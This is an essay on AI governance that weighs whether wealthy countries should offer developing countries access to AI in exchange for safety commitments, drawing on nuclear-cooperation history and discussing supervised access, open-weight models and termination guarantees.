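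Competition between the United States and China gives developing countries better offers, but it makes safety conditions harder to attach. If both attached the same data centre rule to their chips and loans, a country could no longer avoid the rule by changing supplier. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a risk consultancy, suggested in the same forum that AI safety might be one of the few subjects on which the two countries can find common ground. Agreeing on a common export condition would be a fairly small test of whether they can, since it would not limit either country's own models.

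### Whether wider access also spreads risk

In 1974, India tested its first nuclear device, which used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exchanging access to AI for safety commitments could go wrong in the same way, because chips bought for medical research can also run a model that searches for weaknesses in a power grid.

The nuclear evidence is mixed. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries with more civilian nuclear cooperation agreements were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Nicholas Miller later found that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek weapons. He argued that such programmes also attract attention and make a country more vulnerable to sanctions. Access to AI might likewise give outsiders more influence over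 how a country uses it, but only if they can monitor that use and withdraw access.

Donors can reduce the danger of misuse by choosing what they provide. A weather-warning system or a model that reads eye scans is of little use to a hacker. For general-purpose AI, a country could use a model that stays on the developer's servers. A health ministry, for example, would give its staff individual accounts, the developer would screen requests for signs of hacking or weapons work, and independent auditors would check a sample of the records. Someone who tried to misuse the model could lose access within minutes.

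Supervision has disadvantages for the recipient. Auditors might see confidential medical records unless the ministry removed names first, and a foreign developer would learn a lot about how the government works. The supplier could also switch the model off for political reasons. Many governments therefore prefer models with published weights.

Chinese companies have supplied many of those models, but that may change. In the DigiChina forum, Schaefer noted that open models become more dangerous to release as they grow more powerful, and that rising training costs make closed models more attractive to companies. She expects China to set stricter rules on what developers may publish. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies pointed to media reports that China might restrict access to its open models, though she could not tell whether the motive was safety or fear of losing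 technology. Developing countries therefore cannot fully rely on China's offer either.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) argues that withholding access to AI through export controls makes countries less willing to cooperate on safety. Most of the contributors work at Chinese institutions, and China is the main target of American controls, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Still, a government would plausibly be reluctant to share incident reports with a country that refuses to sell it chips.

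A fair deal would probably combine supervised access to the most capable models with weaker open models that a country can run itself. The supplier could promise 90 days' notice before ending the service, except in an emergency, so that a hospital would have time to switch to the local model. But the US government would want to decide what counts as an emergency. After the US order on Anthropic's models in June, a developing country would have good reason to ask for a promise that covers such orders before it accepts any safety commitment in return.
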